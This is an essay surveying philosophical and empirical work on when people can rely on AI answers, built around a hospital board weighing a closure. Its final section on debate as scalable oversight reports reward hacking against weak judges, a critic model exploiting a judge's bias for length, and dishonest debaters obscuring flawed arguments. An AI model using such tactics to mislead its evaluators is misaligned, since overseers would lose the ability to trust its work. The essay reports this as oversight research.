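Relying on a model in the way we rely on a car doesn't require that it can testify. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that generative AI isn't reliable even in this weaker sense.

Pritchard first considers the kind of trust we place in people, which requires them to say what they believe. He borrows Lackey's example of a creationist teacher who teaches evolution well because it's her job. Pritchard thinks her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out she didn't believe it, but he also says they can and should rely on what she taught them. A source can therefore be worth believing even if it doesn't merit this kind of trust.

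Pritchard's more damaging argument is that generative AI is reliable but not *safe*. An outcome is safe if it couldn't easily have failed to happen. A badly designed parachute might open 99% of the time but come close to failing on every jump, and Pritchard wouldn't call it trustworthy. He applies the same idea to beliefs. If a lottery ticket has one chance in ten million of winning, your belief that it has lost is almost certainly true, but he denies that you know this from the odds alone, because the balls could easily have fallen differently. You can know it from a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the right numbers.

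Pritchard thinks generative AI is unsafe because it is indifferent to the truth. It usually gives accurate answers because it imitates expert ones, but it can easily produce falsehoods, and it tends to withdraw them as soon as a user objects. On his view, you can't gain knowledge just by trusting it, but you can by combining its answers with independent support.

This conclusion is too broad for a whole technology, though it may be right for many questions. How easily an answer could have been wrong depends on the question. A model may answer correctly however the question is phrased if thousands of its training documents state the fact, but it could easily get a birthday wrong if the date appeared only once. Pritchard leaves open that future AI could be safe, but he describes generative AI as a mimic that doesn't understand its own words. Whether or not models understand, they do more than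 repeat what people have written. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found machine-checked refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which no human had managed to refute.

### When explanation and success come apart

We often judge whether people understand something by asking them to explain it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested how well this works for language models by comparing their explanations with the results of their actions.

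In one task, the model tried to make programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that turns code into something a processor can run. It could see only indirect measurements of what the hardware was doing. In the other task, it adjusted 24 settings that control how a neural network trains, and could see the network's errors directly. Each trial lasted ten rounds. In each round, the model stated a hypothesis and acted on it, and Chacón Sartori recorded whether the result improved and whether the measurements changed as the hypothesis implied.

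On the compiler task, 72% of the actions succeeded but only 41% of the explanations matched the measurements. So in at least 31% of the rounds, the action succeeded but the explanation didn't match. In one run the model predicted a speed-up from fewer cache misses, which happen when a processor fails to find data in its fast memory. The program did get faster, by at most 1.3%, but the miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%.

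The pattern reversed on the neural network task, where 90% of the explanations matched but only 60% of the actions worked. In one round the model correctly identified why training had become unstable, but after it applied a remedy, the network's error on its validation data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

Chacón Sartori suggests that the reversal may be due to how much the model could observe, though he notes that the two tasks differed in other ways. In his account, the model could still use good rules of thumb from its training text when measurements were poor, but it couldn't determine why they worked. With good measurements, it could diagnose the problem but not always fix it. He also estimates that the individual percentages could be off by 10 to 15 points, since a measurement can change by coincidence.

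The experiment shows that a successful recommendation can come with a wrong explanation, and the prescribed format made the wrong explanations as orderly as the right ones. If the board found that a model's past advice on staffing had worked, it couldn't assume that the model's explanation was correct. But his percentages don't establish his conclusion that the model's actions weren't properly based on its explanations. A doctor can choose a treatment because of a correct diagnosis and still see the treatment fail.

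### Whether training passes on human corrections

A model might inherit some reliability from the people who wrote its training text, because they observed things, measured them and corrected each other. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, asks how much of this reliability a model inherits.

Philosophers usually discuss a model's connection to the world as a problem of *grounding*, or how its words come to refer to anything. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate the messages between two stranded people, without seeing the islands they write about. Some philosophers conclude that the octopus's words would be disconnected from the islands, while others argue that language can refer to things without such contact. Reynolds thinks the answer leaves a separate question open, because words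 can refer to the world even if their source has no way to correct them.

The sentence "the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" means the same thing whether a laboratory or a language model produces it. A laboratory might produce it with a calibrated instrument, and can discover an error by checking the instrument's logs and standards. A model might produce it because numbers like that are common in lab reports, and in that case it has no way to discover that the sentence is false.

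Reynolds calls the benefit of past corrections *derivative answerability*. A model has it if people corrected the original claims against the facts and the effects of those corrections survived both the selection of training text and the training itself. Neither condition is guaranteed. A large body of propaganda can shape a model as strongly as a scientific literature can, even though its writers mostly revised their claims to be more persuasive. A system has *live answerability* only if a new discrepancy can affect what it produces now.

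To correct new mistakes, a system needs access to the relevant facts, a way to detect when its answer doesn't match them, and a check that doesn't repeat the original error. The mismatch also has to be specific enough to guide a response, and the system has to improve its answer in time. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a monitor that correctly warns when the readings drift, but everyone ignores the warnings. This system meets every condition except the last, because the warnings don't lead to any correction.

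Tools and human reviewers can supply what a model lacks, so Reynolds assesses the model together with them. Training against an automatic checker corrects the model while it lasts, but afterwards a model that learned arithmetic this way still can't determine whether today's sales figure is right.

Reynolds concludes that a model trained on text learns from human testimony but does not gain the standing of a person who testifies. He predicts that it will preserve general patterns better than exact quotations and sources, which fits the invented medical references in the neurocritical care study. He also predicts that letting a model look up records will help it answer questions that guidelines settle, but not questions that require a new measurement from the patient. He has designed experiments to test this but has so far tried his analysis only on simulated data.

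On hard-to-verify questions, human text may contain few corrections for a model to learn from. People have caught many mistakes in arithmetic, and textbooks reflect that. But nobody has observed how many patients would have lived if a merged hospital had stayed separate. A live connection to Northside's records would let a model correct its patient numbers, but the records wouldn't show what would have happened without the merger.

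### When nobody can check the answer

The board can't easily find out whether a model meets the functional view's conditions for being an authority on hospital mergers. Robertson (2025) argues in *AI, Trust and Reliability* that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable AI system if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning good evidence from past cases. Such evidence exists for AlphaFold2 but mostly not for merger forecasts. The model might still be better placed than the board to judge a merger, which would make it a *de facto* authority, like Cassandra, but the board would have no good grounds for recognising it as one.

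Requiring understanding doesn't avoid the problem, because the board then needs a way to test for it. The board could ask the model to explain the merger, answer objections and apply its reasoning to a similar case. Suppose a model that understands mergers passes this interview 95% of the time, and one that has only learned how experts write about them passes 80% of the time. If the board initially thought the two kinds of model equally likely, a pass would raise the probability that the model understands mergers from 50% to only about 54%.

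Many models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which can make the problem worse. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that people read this text as a sign of hidden understanding, and so see the system as superior and defer to it. The paper argues that legitimate authority should rest instead on a sufficient understanding of what the technology can and can't do. Chacón Sartori's method is a more demanding test than an interview, because it compares an explanation with the results of acting on it. But the board wants to know whether to believe the model before closing Northside, when there are no results to compare.

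Nobody can check a human consultant's claims about what would have happened without a merger either. But an interview is better evidence of expertise in a person than in a model, because people seldom learn to explain mergers well without studying them. Other specialists who have worked with the consultant can also say whether their knowledge is reliable in practice. Ferrario's hybrid would help if a health economist used the model and could independently challenge its claims. The board would then rely partly on the economist's understanding, but it would still lack evidence about any claim the economist couldn't assess.

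### Deferring on moral questions

Some philosophers think that deferring to others about what is right would be a mistake even if the source were reliable. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. A trustworthy friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it without thinking further. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that it's wrong, but says she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it's wrong and to work out what follows in similar cases. Hills argues that without this understanding, Eleanor is badly placed to act for the right reasons or to justify herself to other people.

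Sarah McGrath's *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) focuses on moral deference by people who already know the relevant non-moral facts. It seems normal to take a biologist's word for how much pain an animal feels and then decide what to do, but stranger to take someone's word that causing the pain is wrong. This is puzzling if there are moral facts, because some people would presumably be better than others at finding them. It may be that we can't easily tell who those people are. We can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we have no similar independent check on a moral adviser.

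In 2014, Robert Howell anticipated the AI version of this dispute by imagining Google Morals, a service that gives correct answers to moral questions. He argued that relying on it could still reflect or cause a failure to develop good character. His objection is to the effect of deference on the user, so making the service more accurate wouldn't remove it.

Other philosophers defend moral deference. Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than other testimony. People may have good reason to ask a friend when they suspect their interests are distorting their judgement. In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch imagines having to decide whether to support a war when he knows a friend judges such questions more reliably. If he ignores her so that he can reach his own view, he exposes other people to a greater risk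 of injustice for the sake of his own moral development.

Enoch's argument is strong when a mistake would harm other people, as it would harm residents of the city's poorest district if the board wrongly closed Northside. But he assumes he has evidence that his friend is reliable. High ratings for a model's moral advice show what people find convincing, which isn't evidence that the model is reliable. A board member could compare the model's past advice with their own later judgements, but that would measure agreement with one person's considered views, which may be wrong. The comparison would also work only if the advice hadn't changed those views. In the trolley experiment by Krügel et al., participants' judgements varied greatly with the advice they had read, so the advice may cause some of the later agreement.

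Hills's objection still allows people to ask a model for reasons without accepting its verdict. The board might learn from a model that the longer journeys would fall mainly on people without cars, but it would still have to judge for itself how much that matters. Supplying reasons doesn't ensure that people use them, though, since the trolley participants followed advice without an argument about as often as advice with one.

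Practical advice often combines factual and moral claims in a single recommendation. The board can rely on a model for ambulance times without deferring to it on moral questions. But if it also relies on the model's recommendation to close Northside, it accepts the moral claim that the savings justify longer journeys for the poorest district, even if it meant to rely on the model only for the facts.

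## How far a good record on checkable questions carries over

Suppose the board's model has answered thousands of checkable questions about hospitals, nearly all of them correctly. The board might then set aside its own opinion about Northside and adopt the model's answer, which philosophers call preemption. How sensible that is depends on whether success on questions people can check predicts success on questions they can't.

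### Why a good record might replace your own reasons

The main argument for preemption, which Lange credits to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, is that if a source has a better track record than you do, you will be right most often by adopting its answer every time. Mixing in your own opinion only lowers your accuracy towards its original level.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a board member on 70%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions in every 100, and the model will be right on 27 of those. If the board member sides with their own view in a randomly chosen quarter of the disagreements and with the model in the rest, they will be right 85% of the time, compared with 90% if they always side with the model.

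Lange calls the extension of this argument to machines *AI Preemptionism*. The extension has some extra appeal because an AI system in a narrow field doesn't get tired and can improve much faster than a person gains experience.

But the example assumes that the board member's reasons are equally good on every question. Suppose they know something unusual about a few questions and are right on those 95% of the time. When they disagree with the model on one of those questions, they will be right about 68% of the time, so they should overrule it. On the preemption view they should ignore what they know, whereas on the total evidence view they should weigh it together with the model's answer.

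The total evidence view is better in principle, since nobody gains accuracy by ignoring good evidence. Its advantage in practice depends on whether people can tell when their own reasons are unusually good. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who overruled a model did slightly worse than the model would have done.

### When Lange would withhold deference

Lange defends the total evidence view with three objections to preemption, each of which he thinks is more serious for AI than for human authorities. First, an authority may not have considered something you know. Because an AI system's reasoning is hidden and its past success is impressive, users may wrongly assume that it has taken their point into account. Second, preemption can trap people in a community that trusts a bad authority, an objection he takes from Jennifer Lackey. People can sometimes spot bias or inconsistency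 in a human expert, but Lange thinks AI systems show fewer such signs. Third, someone who gives up their own reasons and receives only a verdict has no reasons left, like a doctor who accepts a diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan mattered.

These objections apply more to a system that classifies scans than to a language model, which will give reasons when asked and reconsider if the user mentions a new fact. This advantage is limited because a model's explanation can be wrong even when its advice works, as Chacón Sartori found.

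Lange's own rule is that a user should defer to a recognised AI authority by default, but withhold or revisit that deference if:

- the claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system,
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees, or
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

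This is closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests, since the user defers when none of the conditions applies. Some defenders of preemption, including Grundmann, already let people withdraw deference when they have evidence against the source's credibility. Lange mainly adds a role for the user's own knowledge of the subject. A board member who knows that the bridge between the two hospitals will close next year should raise it, whatever the model's record. Lange also expects specialists who stay alert for such cases to keep the skills needed to catch a mistake.

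The condition about validated domains matters most for hard-to-verify claims. Validating a system means comparing its answers with correct ones obtained another way. The board can do this for patient numbers and ambulance times, but not for the number of deaths that closing Northside would cause. On a strict reading, the board should therefore defer to the model on almost no hard-to-verify question, however good its record is elsewhere. The condition about disagreement also requires validation, because the board can't tell whether two authorities are comparably reliable without some record for each.

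The board could instead define the domain as "hospital planning", which would cover both the patient numbers and the lives lost, but it would then be assuming that success on one kind of question carries over to the other. Lange doesn't say how wide a domain should be. He thinks few current AI systems meet his standards, and that the closest are narrow ones, such as medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation.

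### What human experts learn from experience

Human experts also get most of their feedback on some questions and give advice on others. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied biases in judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how skilled professionals make decisions, came from rival traditions and tried to agree on when to trust an expert's intuition. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that it depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities.

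A predictable environment in this sense can still involve a lot of luck. A good poker player often loses a hand, but good play reliably improves the chance of winning. Learning the regularities takes long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The two conditions are connected because experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

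Experts on hard-to-verify questions mostly don't meet these conditions. A health economist who has advised on twenty mergers has seen twenty sets of accounts, but has never seen what would have happened without them. In such a field, experts can practise for decades without their views converging. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly regarded geopolitical analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

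A later tournament compared specialists with *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting. In 2022, 169 members of the two groups took part in discussions of long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The long-term questions, which were the point of the tournament, are still open.

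Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuitive judgements, and an economist can also lay out an argument for others to examine. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions still make it harder to object that AI does worse than humans on these questions, because nobody has shown how well humans answer them.

During training, automatic checks give a language model an enormous amount of quick, clear feedback on its mathematics and code. When it predicts what a hospital merger would do, the most it gets is people's approval of its answer. Like the economist, the model therefore has the right kind of experience in some fields and little or none in others.

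### Training on one task to do another

Bowkis and colleagues describe the problem of carrying skill from one field to the other by distinguishing a *true task*, which the developer wants done, from a *training proxy*, a related task that is easier to train for. In one of their examples, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

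There is a decent reason to expect skill at the proxy to carry over. Both tasks involve predicting how models behave, and an agent that became good at the proxy might have learned what drives that behaviour. But the proxy rewards the agent only for predicting the results of existing tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, the agent could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments. To find out whether that had happened, the developer would have to judge the agent's experiments, which they can't do reliably.

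According to Bowkis and colleagues, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in a February 2026 interview that training on a growing range of mostly checkable tasks will produce skill on other tasks too. Models already write well, for instance, although there are no clear criteria for good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is easy to supervise, because people can judge it well enough to train a model on their ratings. A model's skill at writing therefore need not have carried over from checkable tasks.

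That reply rules out the example as evidence, but it doesn't show that broad training fails. Skill may well carry over to many hard-to-supervise tasks, though a developer would see much the same evidence whether or not it did.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either understand generalisation well enough to predict when skill will carry over, or get better at judging the task they actually care about. In the meantime, they suggest experimenting on stand-ins, such as research problems that people solved only after a model's training ended. The model could not have seen the solutions in training, and researchers can now use them to check its work. Forecasting offers many such questions, since a forecast is hard to check when it is made but often easy to check a few months later.

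### Forecasts that have come due

The best AI systems now do about as well as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The AI team trailed by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 it trailed by 0.26 points, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. However, four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system.

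Claims of parity made before 2026 rested on weaker evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that most came from backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened, so the outcome may have appeared in its training text or in a search result. The Metaculus questions, by contrast, were still open when the systems answered them.

Another live test, ForecastBench, reached a similar result by a different method. It uses the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens, and someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Earlier in 2026, superforecasters led the best models by 0.017, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. In July, the institute's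 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticisms are specific. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters made them largely alone, without the discussion and updating they normally rely on. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the old human data among its own caveats and planned a new round for autumn. The Metaculus result doesn't have this weakness, because its professionals and the AI systems answered the same questions that season.

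Good Judgment also objects that some systems may be copying the current market prices that ForecastBench shows entrants for some questions. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 entrants had scored worse than the price they were given, and that no entrant, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it.

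Copying a good market price is a sensible way to forecast, but it limits what the board can learn from the system's record. A system could match the market on a thousand questions by finding out what informed people already think. It would have no market price to copy when estimating how many deaths closing Northside would cause.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked agents built on eight models 287 questions as of July 1, 2026. They kept prediction-market sites out of the agents' search results and screened out pages published after that date. On the 54 questions that had a market price, the best agents matched it. Across all the questions, though, even the best agent's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a forecaster who always says 50%. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than that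 forecaster. Some had followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, and others had applied correct evidence to the wrong case.

### From what will happen to what would happen

The board also wants to know what closing Northside would cause, which is a different kind of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains why an ordinary forecast doesn't settle it. A forecaster might correctly predict more deaths the following year in cities that close an emergency department. But cities may close departments because their hospitals are already failing, in which case deaths would have risen anyway.

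About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

Nobody can replay a real year with Northside open. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by asking models about simulated worlds. They pause a simulation, give the model a written report on it and ask what will happen next. They then restart the simulation from the same point 1,000 times with different random events, so they know how likely each outcome was. They asked the same 24 models about a city-building game, a strategy game with five rival civilisations and an epidemic.

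| World and type of question | Simple forecast to beat | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| City, events with a 5% to 95% chance | How often such events happen in other cities | 17 of 24 |
| City, rarer events | The same | 16 of 24 |
| Strategy game, events with a 5% to 95% chance | How often such events happen in other games | None of 24 |
| Strategy game, rarer events | The same | 9 of 24 |
| Strategy game, after learning one new fact | A forecast that ignores the fact | None of 24 |
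| Epidemic without a vaccine | Standard equations for how epidemics spread | 7 of 24 |
| Epidemic with a vaccine | A forecast that ignores the vaccine | All 23 that answered every question |

Most of these models beat the simple forecast in the city, but that was a poor guide to the strategy game, where only 9 did so on the rarer events and none did on events with a 5% to 95% chance. General ability was a poor guide there too. Across all the tasks, models that did better on other public tests forecast much better (a rank correlation of 0.86), which supports the idea that broad training carries over. For the strategy game's questions about events with a 5% to 95% chance, the correlation was only 0.18.

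The comparison is a little harsh on the models. They received a single report from an early stage of the game, while the simple forecast drew on how other games had gone. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning setting where they could, so the same models might do better at a higher one.

When the models received a relevant new fact, they usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount, so on average the forecasts became no more accurate. Likewise, if a board asks a model how an extra ambulance would change the death toll, the model may be right that deaths would fall but badly wrong about how many fewer there would be.

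Errors can carry over too. In the strategy game, the models gave figures that outcomes should have exceeded at most 25% of the time. In the longest-range forecasts, outcomes exceeded those figures 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same error when models forecast historical measles cases in the United States.

Even forecasters with excellent records have trouble in some subjects. According to Alexander, in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%. In September OpenAI released an AI proof that settled one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. This alone doesn't prove the forecasters were badly calibrated, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but Alexander says they have underestimated AI progress every year.

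### Whether "probably" keeps its meaning

Readers could cope with uneven accuracy if the model's wording showed which claims were uncertain. They might learn from checkable questions that claims marked "I think" are usually right, then use the phrase as a guide on questions they can't check.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether phrases that express uncertainty keep their meaning from one task to another. They sampled several answers to each question and treated a statement as confident if the other answers seldom contradicted it. For each of 13 models, they calculated the average confidence behind each phrase on one set of questions and used it to predict the confidence behind the same phrase on another set.

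Within a single task this worked fairly well. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different task, the average error rose to 0.26. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but the error rose for all 13 models. So a phrase that signals high confidence on a medical question may signal much less on a legal one.

The study measured how consistent the models' answers were, which, as Ding found, is only weakly related to whether they are right.

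### When the answer key is wrong

A track record also depends on the people who mark the answers. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked experts for 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and each had a definite answer that was hard to guess. Contributors often adapted a problem they had solved in a recent paper, changing it enough that the published answer no longer applied. In one problem, the solver had to rework equations for a five-dimensional spacetime to fit four dimensions.

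GPT-6 Astra, on its own with web search and programming tools, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3 each. Two weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged in the four-dimensional problem. The forecasting agents made a similar mistake when they applied correct evidence to the wrong case.

The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After these were corrected, Astra's answers were right in every such case. Faulty answer keys have been a wider problem in the field. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade leading physics benchmarks, and found broken evaluations and models scoring close to the maximum.

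As a source gets more accurate, its disagreements with the answer key are more likely to come from errors in the key. Suppose an expert-written key is wrong on 4% of problems and a model on 2%, that their errors are independent, and that they never give the same wrong answer. When the two disagree, the model will be right about two thirds of the time. Grading strictly by the key would give even a perfect model a score of only 96%.

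The physicists' experience with Astra doesn't show that the board should trust a model over its own experts on Northside, because the physicists didn't take Astra's word for anything. They could rework each calculation until they found the mistake, and the experts who had made it could recognise it. If a model and a health economist disagree about how many deaths the closure would have caused, neither has a calculation that the other must accept. The economist could be wrong, and the mistake might still be recorded as the model's.

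Chandra and colleagues don't think their result shows general skill at physics research. A physicist reaches a concrete calculation only after building a theory and deciding which questions to study with it. In the team's experience, agents have poor taste in problems and are bad at switching to an easier, equally interesting question when the original proves too hard. The team says it can't quantify this and that other researchers may have found otherwise. The experts also had to choose problems with checkable answers, which were easier to find in some branches of physics than in others.

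### What a partial check can establish

The board can put bounds on a model's overall accuracy without knowing how far the model's skill on checkable questions carries over to the rest. Suppose a model has produced 100 statements, the board can check 70 of them, and 95% of those 70 are right. The checked statements contribute 66.5 percentage points to the model's overall accuracy. The other 30 could all be wrong or all be right, so its overall accuracy is between 66.5% and 96.5%.

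In general, if $c$ is the share of statements that somebody can check and $a$ is the accuracy on that share, then

$$ca\;\le\;\text{overall accuracy}\;\le\;ca+(1-c)$$

The gap between the two limits is $1-c$, the share that nobody can check. Better answers to the checkable questions move both limits up but don't bring them closer together. If all 70 checked statements had been right, the range would still be 30 percentage points wide, from 70% to 100%.

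To get a single figure for the model's overall accuracy, the board has to assume something about the 30 unchecked statements. If they are as accurate as the checked ones, the overall figure is 95%. If only half of them are correct, it is 81.5%. The results from the 70 checked statements don't show which assumption is right. The recommendation to close Northside may also depend mainly on the unchecked statements, whose accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

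When there are too many checkable statements to go through, the board can audit a sample. Suppose it chooses 60 at random from several thousand in the model's past reports and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of a clean audit is $(1-e)^{60}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$e=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 4.9\%$$

If more than about 5% of the statements were wrong, fewer than one in twenty audits of about 60 statements would find no errors. When such an audit finds none, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of statements checked, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 statements with no errors.

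The calculation assumes that the auditor catches every error in the sample. In the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewers accepted about 65% of the model's wrong answers about stories when it had been trained with one of the two rewards. An auditor who missed the same share of errors could conclude only that the error rate was below about 14%.

The result also applies only to the kinds of statement the board sampled. If all 60 were about patient numbers and journey times, the 5% limit holds only for statements about those. Auditing 600 of them without finding an error would lower the limit to 0.5%. The board would still have no limit on the error rate for claims about how many deaths a closure would cause, because it sampled none and couldn't have checked them if it had.

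## Methods that stand in for direct checking

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help a weaker judge assess a stronger system's work when the judge has no correct answers to compare it with, as with the deaths that closing Northside might cause. These methods put a claim through a procedure that false claims should usually fail. Passing makes the claim more credible, and how much more depends on how often false claims actually fail.

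### Narrowing a dispute until someone can check it

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole question, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to a point the judge can check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how this could work for a large change to a computer program, with one model as the programmer and the other as the reviewer:

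1. The reviewer claims that a function in the new code returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The programmer traces the function through that input and argues that the value is correct.
3. The reviewer disputes one step, where the function calls a library of existing code.
4. The programmer quotes the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the company runs a version of the library that behaves differently.

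The judge now has to look up a version number instead of reading the whole program. This kind of narrowing can be quick. If an argument has a million steps and the critic narrows the dispute to a tenth of the remaining steps in each round, only one step is left after six rounds.

Debate relies on falsehoods being harder to defend than to refute. A model defending a false answer must eventually make some small claim that the judge can see is false, provided its opponent can find the flaw. If that's right, models that learn to win debates will learn that honest arguments win. Otherwise, the judge will reward whichever model argues better, as Grundmann feared novices would when watching experts argue.

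### People as judges

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about a story that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For model judges the figures were 76% and 48%. The debaters' access to the story explains some of the improvement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too.

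Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Consultancy resembles the common situation of asking one chatbot for advice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

Two later studies gave people claims about the real world and recorded their answers before and after.

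| Study | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3%, 57.6% | 51.3%, 48.8% |

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 that scientific papers had already settled. Half accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half were sceptical of it. A single AI adviser reduced accuracy most when it was wrong and the judge had started out right. After those sessions, only 49% of judges still had the right answer.

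Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides in debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed, which explains the low starting score. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%. A board that adopted these judges' verdicts after a debate would still be wrong about two times in five.

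Carro and colleagues raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3% by combining the votes of several judges and giving more weight to confident ones. Having the judges discuss the debate together did not improve accuracy.

The two studies show that hearing both sides can help. But each debater had only three turns, so the studies hardly tested whether debaters can narrow a long argument down to one decisive point.

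### Models as judges

Training a model takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers would like other models to judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate worked much less reliably with model judges than with human ones. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

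Elasky and colleagues suggest why results vary so much. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the stronger model of each pair proposing and criticising answers and the weaker one judging them. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three pairs, reducing the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked answers much less often when there was a critic. The judge summarised the criticism when it should have verified it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a debate, a developer can measure whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising right answers and whether the judge still checks answers when there is a critic.

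A debate can also serve as a training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, much as Wen and colleagues had reported for human approval. When the model also played a critic who attacked each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

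The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising critiques above a limit of at most 150 words, although they concede that a judge may sometimes need a longer explanation. They also had an answer key, so they could measure how often the judge was wrong. On a hard-to-verify question, a developer who saw the critic win every debate would have to work out whether the answers were bad or the judge was unreliable.

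### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The million-step argument shrinks to one step only if the critic knows which part to attack. If the critic knows that one step is wrong but not which one, and picks a part at random in each round, it will find the mistake one time in a million. A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into many difficult pieces. Its opponent may be certain that the argument fails but unable to say where. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. It arose unintentionally in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

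One response, from Brown-Cohen and others (2024), requires the debater to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. In the software example, the programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. This prevents the debater from hiding flaws, but it gives up the main attraction of debate, which was that nobody had to write or read the whole argument.

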